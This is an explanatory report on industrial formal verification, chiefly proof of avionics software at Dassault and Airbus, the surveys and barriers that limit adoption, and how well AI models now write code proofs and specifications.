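Caduceus supported reasoning about aliasing, but the provers had to show that pointers to different data did not refer to the same memory location. A hundred fields of the same type make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and each pair produced a huge verification condition. The module's functions called one another in 11 levels. For one of the 70 values, Dassault proved all five properties at the bottom six levels, where automatic provers proved about 60 per cent of the conditions. At the higher levels, there were too many conditions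 to prove, and they were too large.

The provers were also fragile. One definition of the sum of an array worked, but another sent the prover into an endless loop because it lacked a condition to stop the prover from expanding it. A specialist might well have spotted this, but Ledinot and Pariente thought that software engineers should not need to know such things. A change to the tools could also make an old proof of unchanged code fail.

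Dassault had not reached its goal after 1.5 person-years. It later had more success on its Falcon jets, where it used abstract interpretation to prove most of the assertions. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the more successful project relied on the more automatic method.

Dassault engineers were trying Caveat and Caduceus in 2004, and Frama-C first appeared in 2008. Some surveys get these dates wrong. *Software is infrastructure* reports that Dassault used Frama-C in a 2004 pilot and that the tool could already handle 85 per cent of the assertions. It seems to combine the year the experiments began with results from several years later. Because Frama-C came later, the proofs for the A380 are also evidence about Caveat and not about Frama-C.

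### Replacing Caveat

The CEA, which had made Caveat, also developed Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs. The tools share a specification language called ACSL, and one of them, WP, computes weakest preconditions. By 2010 Caveat was becoming obsolete and Airbus wanted to replace it with WP, but only if WP could match Caveat's 96 per cent rate of automatic proof.

In 2011 the rate was below 50 per cent, according to Correnson and Souyris. The CEA suggested finishing the proofs in Coq, a proof assistant in which a specialist guides each step, but Airbus did not want that. The automatic provers failed partly because of how WP presented the conditions to them. A prover that can show that A implies B may fail to show that A and C together imply B, because the irrelevant fact C gives it more to search through. The CEA therefore wrote a simplifier called Qed, which shrinks each condition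 before a prover receives it. Three CEA engineers then went through the modules with unfinished proofs one at a time and fixed whatever had blocked the proofs.

Correnson and Souyris list the success rates for 15 Airbus modules. The averages below give each module equal weight.

| Year | Lowest rate | Average | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 35% | 83% | 100% |
| 2014 | 81% | 96% | 100% |
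| 2016, automatic | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 2016, with help from an engineer | 95% | 99.6% | 100% |

It took until 2014 to recover the level of automation that Airbus had had with Caveat. The new tool was better in other ways. For example, it could list the aliasing assumptions that Airbus had previously checked by hand.

The CEA had improved WP on the same modules it used to measure progress, so the rate on other code could be lower. Brahmi and colleagues reported a rate of about 90 per cent for the first projects to use the new process, after engineers had supplied the loop invariants. As with Astrée, much of the automation came from adapting a general method to one customer's programs.

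### Contracts for both proof and testing

Airbus also designed two languages, CoDDA for describing the software's architecture and DCSL for describing the low-level requirements of each function. A compiler turns the DCSL requirements into either an ACSL contract for Frama-C or a test program.

Brahmi and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reports on a data transfer. The function looks at two bits of a hardware register, and DCSL specifies the answer in three cases:

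| Busy bit | Error bit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| on | on or off | still busy |
| off | on | failed |
| off | off | finished |

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. If it read the register twice, the transfer might end between the two reads, and the answer could combine information from two different moments. Frama-C proved the function correct automatically.

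If the project chooses to test the function instead, an engineer supplies only the input values, such as a register with the busy bit on. The generated program sets up the test and checks the answer against the contract. The proof tool can still check that the three cases cover every possible input. Designers can write only conditions that a test program can evaluate, so "for all" can refer only to a finite range of whole numbers, and they cannot require something to happen "eventually".

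By 2018 Airbus was using the process on two medium-sized projects. It could verify about 90 per cent of the code by proof and left assembly code and unusual C to testing. Airbus had hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent. Brahmi and colleagues wrote that it had not met this target. They were confident that the saving would reach 50 per cent, but had no definite measurements of productivity yet.

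SPARK's developers had arrived at a similar idea. In the original language, contracts were comments that only SPARK's own tools could interpret. When the 2012 edition of Ada added contracts to the language itself, the developers redesigned SPARK around them and released the result in 2014. The limiter's postcondition is now part of the program:

```
procedure Limit (X : in Integer; Y : out Integer)
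  with Post => Y <= 10 and Y <= X and (Y = X or Y = 10);
```

A programmer can try to prove this line or check it during tests. The developers also replaced SPARK's old provers with newer automatic ones. In 2019 they added pointers, with the rule that only one pointer at a time may own a piece of data. This rules out harmful aliasing, so provers don't have to handle the thousands of conditions about pairs of pointers that arose at Dassault.

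*Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) recommends choosing a level of assurance for each project, from the absence of basic defects up to full functional correctness. The Eurofighter Typhoon project made a similar choice in the 1990s. It adopted SPARK for its most critical systems, but at first used only the language rules and flow analysis because provers and computers were too limited. Chapman and colleagues, who develop SPARK, wrote in 2024 that people still saw program verification as a niche activity for the most critical projects.

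### A proved compiler

CompCert is the clearest exception to the rule that only narrow methods spread. It is a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. This full functional proof of a complicated program took an enormous effort, but programmers who use CompCert don't have to prove anything, because the one proof covers every program they compile. Siemens and Alstom could similarly spread the cost of their railway proofs over many metros.

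Airbus had two reasons to want CompCert, a verified compiler. At Level A, a developer normally has to trace the compiled code back to the source, and Brahmi and colleagues say that a verified compiler makes this unnecessary. A company can also let the compiler optimise critical code, which others had often avoided because optimised code is hard to trace. *Software is infrastructure* reports that CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12 per cent. Airbus was still transferring the compiler to its projects in 2018, so adoption was slow here too.

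CompCert's guarantee holds only if the source program has no undefined behaviour, and Frama-C's proofs at Airbus assume that there is no overflow or harmful aliasing. Astrée checks these assumptions across the whole program, and CompCert ensures that the results from Astrée and Frama-C also hold for the compiled code. Astrée's narrow, automatic analysis therefore makes the functional proofs more useful, because it covers the run-time errors that unit proof with Caveat had left out. In 2018, engineers still had to check some preconditions by review.

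### Current use

Airbus intended to use the new process for all new avionics software. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (2020), an Airbus presentation, describes unit proof as the method for C code and unit testing as the back-up. In 1999, proof was still an experimental alternative to the usual testing. The presentation doesn't establish how much flying software Airbus has verified by unit proof.

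There is little newer public evidence. *Software is infrastructure*, from 2025, still names unit proof and CompCert as Airbus's methods, but its account of unit proof draws on Moy and Ledinot's 2013 article. It suggests typical savings of 30 to 50 per cent, which it attributes to industry surveys, and acknowledges that Airbus has published no financial estimates.

Some use of formal methods is also hard to recognise. Miller observed that companies often stop calling a technique a formal method once it works, and instead call it something like "model-based development". An engineer who checks a property by pressing a button in a design tool may be using a model checker without thinking of it as one.

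The 2025 survey gives two examples of model checkers used to help with testing. An engineer can ask the tool to show that a decision in the code is never false. If the decision can be false, the tool returns an input that makes it false, which a tester needs for coverage. Rolls-Royce has used a model checker for C in this way to generate tests for safety-critical avionics software. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has used model checkers to generate tests and automate reviews for crew alerts, flight controls and cockpit displays. These systems have thousands of test cases, and according to the survey, model checkers could save hundreds of person-days.

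## How widely are proof methods used, and what has held them back?

Nobody has counted how much of the world's critical software has been verified by proof. The figures people quote come from surveys of engineers who had already used formal methods. Such surveys can show which methods became more common among users, but not how many companies used none.

### What the surveys counted

In 2007 and 2008, Woodcock and three colleagues collected questionnaires about 54 industrial projects. They then enlarged the collection to 62 projects. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods* (Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2009) reports on the enlarged collection. Of the projects, 16 were in transport, 12 in finance and 9 in defence.

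Model checking had grown most, from 13 per cent of the projects in the 1990s to 51 per cent of those from 2000 to 2008, which works out at 3 of 23 and 19 of 37. The use of proof did not change significantly. In the 54-project version it fell from 33 to 22 per cent, but chance could easily produce such a difference with so few projects (7 of 21 and 6 of 27).

This fits the record at Airbus and Rockwell Collins, where automatic methods spread and functional proof stayed rare. But the percentages are shares of projects that used some formal method, so they don't show whether formal methods became more common overall. Model checking's share would be even higher if half the users had given up formal methods between the two decades and the rest had switched to model checking.

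With so few projects, a handful can change a percentage considerably. The figure for model checking after 2000 was 59 per cent in the smaller collection, eight points higher than in the larger one. The two versions also disagree on whether costs more often fell or rose. Woodcock and colleagues wrote that only a tenth of respondents gave a view on cost, with 4 per cent reporting lower costs and 6 per cent higher ones, or about two projects against three. Bicarregui and colleagues wrote that half the projects reported on cost, and that reductions outnumbered increases by five to one. The eight extra projects can't explain this, because even if all eight had saved money, the count would be only ten against three. Either the researchers reclassified some answers or one of the accounts is mistaken, so neither account is a safe basis for saying that formal methods save money.

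### Who answered

The researchers found projects to survey through published papers, mailing lists and personal contacts, and they called the sample "highly biased". About 94 per cent of respondents agreed that formal methods had been a success on their project, and nobody disagreed.

Suppose 100 companies try proof, 20 keep it and 80 give up. The 20 publish papers and go to conferences, so a researcher who recruits there might reach 18 of them but only 2 of the 80. The researcher would find that 90 per cent of users were satisfied, when the real success rate was 20 per cent. Recruiting more people in the same way would not remove this bias.

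In the 62-project review, 85 per cent of responses reported staff who had used formal methods before. This is probably both because companies rarely start using formal methods without an expert and because the researchers mostly knew experts.

Later surveys have the same weakness. In 2020 Garavel and colleagues questioned 130 specialists in formal methods, including three Turing Award winners. ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues summarise the answers in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024). Asked whether formal methods pay, 15 per cent said immediately, 58.5 per cent in the medium and long term, 12.3 per cent only in the long term, and 2.3 per cent never. These are the opinions of people who have built careers on formal methods, and ter Beek and colleagues know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of the methods, for railways. They also cite a survey of 216 professionals in Europe and North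 America that found a growing intention to use formal methods. Those respondents, too, were already users, and they may not have acted on their intentions.

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), the most recent and smallest study, interviewed seven engineers who used Dezyne, a commercial tool that model-checks a design and then generates C or C++ from it. The management of Verum, which sells Dezyne, chose the candidates, and one co-author works there. Chiari and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left out less enthusiastic users. Even so, the engineers were less committed to formal methods than Garavel's experts. Five of the seven thought the quality of a complex system could be assessed without formal methods, compared with 42 per cent of the experts. All seven believed that formal methods shortened the time to market.

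A proper measure of adoption would start from a complete list, such as every Level A program approved in a given year. For each program, it would record how many lines engineers had covered by flow analysis, by checks for run-time errors and by functional proof, and whether the authority had let the proof replace anything. Line counts matter because a yes-or-no survey would count Airbus as a user whether it proved 30,000 lines or 30 million. The same companies would also have to be surveyed for years to identify those that stopped using proof. Bicarregui and colleagues noticed that published reports rarely describe a second use, although 75 per cent of their respondents planned one. Aviation authorities would be in the best position to count, because only they see every program, including the failures.

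### What American aerospace engineers blamed

The *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (2013) asked 31 people at nine American organisations why formal methods were not used more. The organisations were Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Honeywell, Rockwell Collins, Galois, Wind River, NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Army. The interviewers chose people and organisations with a known interest in formal methods, though some had never used them. Eighteen of the 31 said use in their organisation had grown over the previous five years, and two said it had fallen.

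| Type of barrier | Responses | A common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 27 | People need general education in formal methods |
| Tools | 20 | Tools are not user-friendly |
| Industrial environment | 16 | Analysis takes too long |
| Engineering | 11 | Requirements are uncertain |
| Certification | 11 | Proofs earn no credit |
| Misconceptions | 11 | Colleagues are sceptical |
| Scalability | 10 | The methods need a way to scale up |
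| Evidence of benefits | 8 | Decision makers see no advantage over testing |
| Cost | 6 | Analysis is too expensive or too risky |

Cost comes last partly because the categories split one objection into several. An analysis that takes too long is expensive, and a manager who sees no advantage over testing is also judging cost. The sample also affects the ranking, because people who already believe in a method tend to think that others would adopt it if they understood it better. Sceptical managers might have ranked cost first and not mentioned education.

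The suggested remedies follow the same pattern, with 29 concerning education and only five concerning requirements to use formal methods, on contracts or elsewhere. Yet the survey's summary concludes that a decision from the top could overcome most of the barriers, which suggests that ignorance among engineers was not the main problem.

### Cost and scarce skills

The labor required is a serious obstacle to full proof of code. In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, Hillel Wayne, who runs workshops on formal specification, cites IronFleet, a Microsoft project that produced 5,000 lines of proved code in 3.7 person-years. He calls this four lines a day, but it is about six per working day, close to German's figure of five for British avionics.

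A good counterexample is the floating-point unit that the British chip maker Inmos designed in the 1980s for its T800 processor. Inmos began developing the unit in the usual way, but when it saw that testing would take months, it started a formal development alongside. According to Woodcock and colleagues, the formal version was ready at least three months before the conventional one, when each month of delay cost an estimated $1 million. Two bugs later turned up in the unit's microcode, one introduced by a translation program and the other by someone optimising the code by hand. This is better evidence than most because few companies run both methods side by side, but the component was small and had a published standard to serve as its specification.

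Formal specification without full code proof also seems affordable. Amey reports that CDIS, an information system that Praxis built for air traffic controllers around London, cost no more than comparable projects and had about a tenth as many faults. Amey worked for Praxis, and two outside researchers who examined the project's records supported the method only with many reservations. Still, specifications like the one for CDIS did not become common, so cost alone does not seem to explain the limited use of formal methods.

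Garavel's experts most often blamed a shortage of skills, with 71.5 per cent saying that engineers lacked proper training. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (Jones and Thomas, 2020) describes this problem at IBM's laboratory in Hursley, England. Individual programmers from any project could take a course on VDM, a specification notation similar to Z that Jones had helped to create. When a project later needed VDM, no team had enough people who knew it. IBM's German laboratory instead trained whole project groups together. After two weeks of lectures and exercises, each group spent a third week specifying a simplified version of its own product. Several groups used the method successfully.

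But a company can train its engineers in a method and still lose it. The British telecommunications firm STC trained more than 200 engineers in VDM and discrete mathematics over two or three years. When its management changed, two of the people who had taught the courses left for Praxis and took a contract with them. The training does not have to be long. Praxis found that computer science graduates could begin reading a formal specification after five days, though learning to write a good one took a project's worth of practice beside someone experienced. Amey, who had trained as an aeronautical engineer, pointed out that the mathematics of specification is much simpler than that of stress or airflow. Although stress calculations were hard, aircraft designers kept using them and put the mathematics into tools that less specialised engineers could use.

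### Weak tools and hard specifications

In *Automated Formal Methods Enter the Mainstream* (2007), Rushby argues that early formal methods were held back because they arrived before anyone could automate the calculations. Engineers met them as proofs by hand, in university courses or in rules for critical systems, and concluded that nobody would do such work unless a professor or regulator insisted. In his view, engineers became interested once faster provers let tools give useful answers for modest effort, and once toolmakers accepted that a result short of full correctness could be useful. The growth of model checking in the 2000s supports this view.

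Line 14 of the Paris Métro does not fit so well with the idea that weak provers held back functional proof. Its engineers managed full functional proof in the 1990s with the provers of that time. Functional proof also did not become common as provers improved. Microsoft released Z3, an automatic prover that many later verification tools use, in about 2006, yet the iFACTS proofs still covered only run-time errors.

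Users complained less about provers than about the interfaces and other tools around them. About a quarter of the responses to Bicarregui and colleagues mentioned a lack of tools robust enough for industry, and one respondent wrote that the tools "don't lend themselves to use by mere mortals". The American interviewees wanted newer user interfaces and tools that worked together, and thought research money went to making provers more powerful instead. Jones and Thomas warn against expecting too much from tools, because a company that buys one as a quick fix still has to learn the method behind it.

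Someone must specify what a program should do before it can be proved correct. Wayne asks how anyone would specify software that distinguishes parks from birds. Pointing to examples would not be enough, because a proof needs a definition. He observes that many successful proofs concern programs whose purpose is easy to state. CompCert fits this well, since a compiler must not change the meaning of the programs it translates. Westinghouse had developed the Sizewell B software without a formal specification, so analysts had to translate the documents by hand before they could use MALPAS. The work occupied more than 80 people at its height and cost £7 million, and the operator concluded in its own review that the translation accounted for much of the expense.

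However, the difficulty of requirements can also be a reason to write them formally. Most large airliners carry TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. According to Amey, an industry group tried to specify it in English and gave up because the system was too complicated. A group at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a formal specification that became the official one, and reviewers and programmers with no special training could use it. On CDIS, Praxis wrote a formal specification while still bidding for the contract, which led it to send the customer more than 100 questions about what the requirements meant. Answering those questions later would have cost more. Specifications are probably a bigger obstacle when the code already exists, as at Darlington.

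### Bought-in code and weak rules

Writing in CrossTalk about British military aircraft, German said that the formal methods approach of Def Stan 00-55 "has not been widely adopted" and gave two reasons. Some aircraft then entering service had begun development in the late 1970s, before usable tools existed or the standard required proof. On newer projects, short schedules led companies to buy ready-made components, and the civil authorities that governed those components only suggested that suppliers consider formal methods.

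Both reasons are plausible, since an aircraft can take decades to develop and a purchaser can rarely rewrite a supplier's software. They explain much less about new code that a manufacturer writes itself. Airbus, for instance, proved only part of the flight-control software it wrote for the A380. A purchased component can also come with a proof, as CompCert does, but most suppliers have no reason to provide one.

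A rule could give companies a reason to use proof. Praxis proved SHOLIS under a standard that required proof. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods for software at its highest level but does not require them. Jones and Thomas write that large European companies repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory. At a meeting Thomas attended at NATS, the British air traffic service, before it ordered iFACTS, someone objected that if NATS gave its regulator formal proofs as evidence of safety, the regulator might always want evidence that strong.

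Even so, German's own account shows that a requirement may achieve little. The Ministry of Defence had demanded proof since 1991, and twelve years later he found that most suppliers had avoided it. Civil aviation has never required proof. The DO-178 documents leave the choice to the applicant, so ter Beek and colleagues overstate the position when they cite them and call formal methods "an expected and required part" of developing safety-critical aircraft systems.

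### Buyers who do not pay for quality

A company that masters formal methods might still find no buyers. The US National Security Agency asked Praxis to show that the methods were practical by developing Tokeneer, an experimental system that controls entry to a secure area. The agency found no faults in the software and said that the Praxis team was the most productive it had known. Two of the agency's interns learned to extend the program. Jones and Thomas report that none of this led to sales of the SPARK tools or to further projects for the agency. Their admission is credible because Thomas co-founded Praxis and had reason to present the project as a success.

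Amey thought that software contracts discouraged quality. Suppose one company bids £12 million for a system that will work as specified. Another bids £10 million, expecting to charge £4 million for changes once the inevitable gaps in the requirements appear. The second company wins, the customer pays £14 million, and the first company learns that being careful lost it the contract. Amey also said that customers ask for more than they expect to get, so both sides treat the contract as the opening position in a negotiation.

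A warranty can change this. On the certification system for MULTOS smart cards, Praxis and its customer agreed that the Z specification would settle what the system should do, and Praxis promised to correct any deviation from it at its own expense. Without a precise specification, the two sides could argue indefinitely about whether a problem was a fault or a new request. Praxis gave a similar warranty on CDIS, covering major faults for five years. The contract was worth more than the company's annual turnover, and Thomas told Jones that he had "bet the company on VDM". So some buyers do value fewer defects, at least when the seller accepts the financial risk, which most software suppliers have never had to do.

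### Cheaper methods that also improve

Wayne gives the most general explanation, which is that companies want the greatest improvement for their money and can spend it on testing, code review or a safer programming language instead of proof. He thinks going from 90 to 99 per cent correct is much easier than going from 99 to 100. As an example, he cites Cleanroom, a method that combines thorough documentation, flow analysis and code review without any proofs, as producing less than one bug per thousand lines, though he says readers should be sceptical of the numbers.

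In *There Was No Formal Methods Winter* (2021), published in his newsletter Computer Things, Wayne argued that industry had not abandoned formal methods, because it had never been very interested in them. Provers had become easier to use, but tests and programming languages had improved too, and methods that aim for complete correctness come with restrictions that the alternatives avoid. The maker of a messaging app, for example, might reasonably prefer a version that crashes once a week to one that never crashes but runs at a third of the speed. He concluded that formal methods "will never be widespread", though they still had plenty of room to grow.

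Wayne's forecast went against his commercial interest, since he sells training in the subject. Altran's later move from functional proof towards random testing supports the forecast. His argument is weaker where the cheaper method has already reached its limit. Amey describes a communications controller that Bell Labs in Spain had simulated at length and considered almost finished. Colleagues who offered to run a model checker on it very quickly found an error that would at best have slowed the device and more probably have lost messages. Wayne was also writing before AI could write long proofs, a change that directly affects the cost of proof in his comparison.

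Some rival techniques have also borrowed from formal methods. Concolic testing, for example, runs a program on an ordinary input and records the conditions that the input satisfied at each branch. A solver then looks for another input that would take a different branch. A Microsoft tool of this kind found about a third of the bugs that were discovered by feeding altered files to programs during the development of Windows 7. Concolic testing can't prove that no bugs remain, but it relies on the same sort of automated logic as a program prover.

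### A growing niche

People who think formal methods are becoming more common point mostly to companies outside aviation. In *Formal verification: will the seedling ever flower?*, the Altran engineers White, Matthews and Chapman (2017) described twenty years of successful projects, some of national importance, but saw the techniques as still confined to an industrial niche. Three fields give the most reason to think the techniques might spread.

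Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, uses proof for several purposes, including checking the policies that customers write to specify who may read their stored data. A mistake in a policy can expose the data to everyone. A service called Zelkova translates each policy into logic, and a solver determines whether the policy could allow any request that it shouldn't. Customers do not have to write a specification. Instead, a related tool shows them what their policies allow, and they mark each finding as intended or not. Ter Beek and colleagues report that by late 2022, Zelkova and the services built on it generated more than a billion solver queries a day.

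That number reflects Amazon's size more than the spread of proof, because a small group of specialists built the service and everyone else just uses it. But the company has also verified harder things, including a library of basic cryptographic operations, with proofs that extend to the versions for particular processors. It reruns the proofs for part of its storage service whenever programmers change the code. This account comes partly from Chapman, who had moved from Altran to Amazon, and it includes the recollection that many of the company's leaders were sceptical in 2016.

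Operating systems are a second field where proof methods are used. Every program on a computer depends on the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, so a proof about the kernel benefits all of them. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build on seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof that extends down to the binary code. Microsoft checked a narrower property, whether the drivers that connect Windows to printers and other devices used the system correctly.

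Hardware designers have adopted proof methods most widely. Verification of all kinds takes more than half the effort of designing a modern chip, and manufacturers can seldom correct a chip after selling it. A design error in one chipset cost Intel an estimated $700 million. AMD, Arm, IBM and Intel have all used the theorem prover ACL2, and the standard commercial design tools include some formal checks that engineers can run without knowing much about the underlying logic. According to ter Beek and colleagues, a shortage of experts limits further growth even in hardware.

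Unlike most avionics suppliers, Amazon and Intel pay for both their own verification and their own failures, and can use one proof for a component that they run or sell in enormous numbers. This supports the case for a growing niche, but it also supports Wayne's view, since few software companies are in the same position.

### Mandates, champions or payback

A company can decide to try proof because of a rule, an enthusiast or a saving, but it may not keep using it. In the six cases below, it is reasonably clear what happened later.

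| Case | Did a rule require it? | Supporters inside the organisation | Payback | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British defence software, such as SHOLIS | Yes, from 1991 | Strong at Praxis, weak elsewhere | Good for specification proofs, unclear for code proofs | The standard became obsolete in 2005 |
| CICS at IBM | No | Strong at first, then many moved on | Fewer late faults on one release | Little trace by 2011 |
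| Tokeneer | No | Strong at Praxis | No further sales | No further projects for the agency |
| Metro software in B | Recommended | Strong at RATP and its suppliers | Repeated with each metro | Still in use |
| Unit proof at Airbus | No | Strong | Claimed, but without published figures | Became the preferred method for C code |
| Amazon Web Services | No | Strong | Repeated across many customers | Growing |

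Mandates have the weakest record. They led to the proof work on SHOLIS, and smart-card security requirements led to the Mondex proof, but a supplier that uses proof only to satisfy a rule has no reason to continue when the rule lapses. The railway standard's recommendation seems to have done more good than the British mandate, perhaps because RATP and its suppliers already wanted to use B.

Champions matter a great deal when a company adopts a formal method, and the method can fall out of use when they leave. CICS, which IBM sells to banks and retailers for processing transactions, had well over half a million lines of code by 1988. From the early 1980s IBM worked with Oxford University to specify parts of it in Z. The results for one release showed fewer problems late in development, and IBM and Oxford won a Queen's Award in 1992. When several of the participants met in 2011, they found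 little sign that anyone at IBM's Hursley laboratory still used Z. Jones, who had been a consultant on the project, had once noted that a fairly senior manager, on being told that Z was only mathematical notation, replied "I hate mathematics". He and Steve King, who had worked on the project from Oxford, blamed Z's decline on people more than technology. They said that too few supporters had been inside IBM, some had moved to other jobs, and less sympathetic managers had taken over the decisions.

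Harlan Mills avoided this problem at another division of IBM by persuading its director to attend the first course. No manager below the director could then claim to be too busy, which was a way to gain many champions instead of relying on one.

CICS also shows that a benefit is not enough to keep a method in use if it comes only once or goes to someone other than whoever paid for the work. Careful specification delays coding, so a manager who measures progress by the amount of code sees the delay long before the saving. In the lasting cases in the table, the organisation that pays for the proofs also receives the payback, which recurs with each new metro, aircraft program or customer. On this evidence, repeated payback predicts lasting use better than a mandate or a champion does, although a champion usually has to keep the work going until the payback arrives.

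Six well-known cases can't settle the question, and companies may call a method worthwhile because they have kept it for other reasons. But NATS, the customer for CDIS, was not required to use formal methods and did not sell them. It found CDIS easier to integrate than any other system it had bought. Failures were so rare that after a few years NATS asked Praxis to retrain its staff, who had forgotten how to restart the system. Despite the worry about what its regulator might ask for next time, NATS went back to Praxis for iFACTS.

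## Would AI that writes proofs remove the obstacles seen in avionics?

At Dassault, an engineer spent nearly six months proving four properties of some C code. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that an AI model proved 1,325 theorems about Rust programs in about 35 hours, for $1,792. The Rust programs were small, and Rust's rules exclude the harmful aliasing that Dassault later struggled with, so the two jobs aren't equivalent. Even so, the price of a proof has clearly fallen a lot.

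Besides proving verification conditions, however, an avionics team has to write the specification, annotate the code with loop invariants, qualify the proof tool, show that the object code keeps the properties proved about the source code, and persuade the certification authority. AI has transformed the proving and much of the annotating, but has helped far less with the other tasks.

### Proofs and annotations

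Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications for which a model had to write both the program and the proof. They called this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes code from a plain-language description without a proof. The specifications were in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny has built-in contracts, and Verus adds them to Rust. Both pass verification conditions to automatic provers, as SPARK does. In Lean, the program's author has to supply the proof.

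Nine models had five attempts at most of the tasks and received the error messages after each failure. Between them, the models solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the Lean tasks. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent, respectively.

Newer models have overtaken these results. DafnyBench is a set of 782 programs with their invariants and assertions removed. The best model restored enough of them for a proof in 68 per cent of cases in June 2024 and 89 per cent in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper also introduces a harder set of 250 competition problems, where the AI had to write the program as well as the proof. The paper's system solved 56.4 per cent of these, but only 28 per cent of the hardest group.

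*VeriContest* (2026) tests each stage separately on about 1,000 competition problems in Rust. The strongest of ten models scored as follows:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the code from a description | 97.51% |
| Write the formal specification | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | 13.82% |
| Do all three | 6.76% |

Proof looked like the bottleneck for only a few months. Serbanuta and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the verifier they used, translated the programs and specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved every theorem, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. It could make up to 40 submissions per theorem, while the original test had allowed only one, but 71 per cent of the proofs passed on the first submission.

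They also tried the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. Opus 5.5 solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. It may have seen some of those proofs in training, but nobody had published Lean proofs of the theorems. The result also did not depend on one model. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved all ten theorems in a sample even at their lowest effort setting, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest.

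Dijkstra thought that finding a loop invariant took invention, and AI can now find such invariants. One of the programs reverses the digits of a number by repeatedly moving the last digit of `cur` to the end of `res`. For 123, the pair (cur, res) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The model's invariant was that continuing from any of these pairs gives the same final answer. At the end `cur` is 0, so `res` must be that answer. The model needed about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

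The length of a proof is no longer the limit either. Understanding AI (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they record in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because a computer checked every step, nobody had to read the whole proof to accept the result. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

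The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians have agreed on its statement since 1859. Aircraft software has no such agreed statement of what to prove, so engineers have to write one for every function and rewrite it when the requirements change.

Flight-control software also calculates with fractions, which are still awkward to handle in proofs. Serbanuta and colleagues had to replace a floating-point square root with a whole-number version because their translation had no model of floating-point numbers. As with Caveat, this limitation matters less for code like the A380's self-tests.

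### Wrong and trivial specifications

The closest experiment to Airbus's unit proof uses the same tool, Frama-C, and the same contract language, ACSL. In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.4 write both a C function and its contract from requirements in plain English. When a proof failed, the system diagnosed the cause and revised the contract and sometimes the code.

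Changing the code can help because two correct programs may differ greatly in how easy they are to prove. Wang and Sun give the example of a function that finds the first position of a value in an array. The prover ran out of time on a version that moved a pointer through the array, but it succeeded on one that counted positions with `i`, because the invariant could directly express that positions 0 to i − 1 had already been searched.

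Of 435 functions across three sets of problems, 298 passed the prover. Wang and Sun then compared the contracts with the English requirements and rejected 51 of the 298 as trivial, contradictory or unclear. Compared with a single attempt by the same model, the final success rate rose from 5.5 to 44.5 per cent on the first set, from 44.3 to 80.0 per cent on the second, and from 6.5 to 58.7 per cent on the third.

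These rates still overstate success by avionics standards, because a contract could count as a success if it covered only one branch of the requirement. For the limiter, "if x > 10, then y = 10" might be enough, though it allows any output when x is 10 or less. An applicant using DO-333 would have to show that the requirements specified an output for every input.

Other approaches produce proofs that establish even less. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier AI system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 164 simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. However, 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right. The earlier system's prompt had caused this, because its example had no postcondition either.

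Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the separate specification. That figure overstates the problem a little, because a useful postcondition can stand on its own. But referring to the specification doesn't guarantee much. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies that specification. In their system, every verified component referred to its specification, yet 11 per cent of the verified programs in one set and 15 per cent in another failed hidden tests.

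Better models might write better specifications, but a model can also make the same mistake about a requirement in both the contract and the code. The proof then succeeds even though the code is wrong. This could have happened with Aérospatiale's register function if someone had misread the same bit when writing its contract and code.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK. Philipp, who works for the German company secunet, supervised the agents, using first GPT-5.5 and then Claude Opus 4.8. The tools proved all 49,280 verification conditions for the 77,700 lines of code. But in a program for SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when calculating the encryption keys. No contract specified the order, so the proofs did not detect the error. The connection appeared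 to start normally, and the error emerged only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

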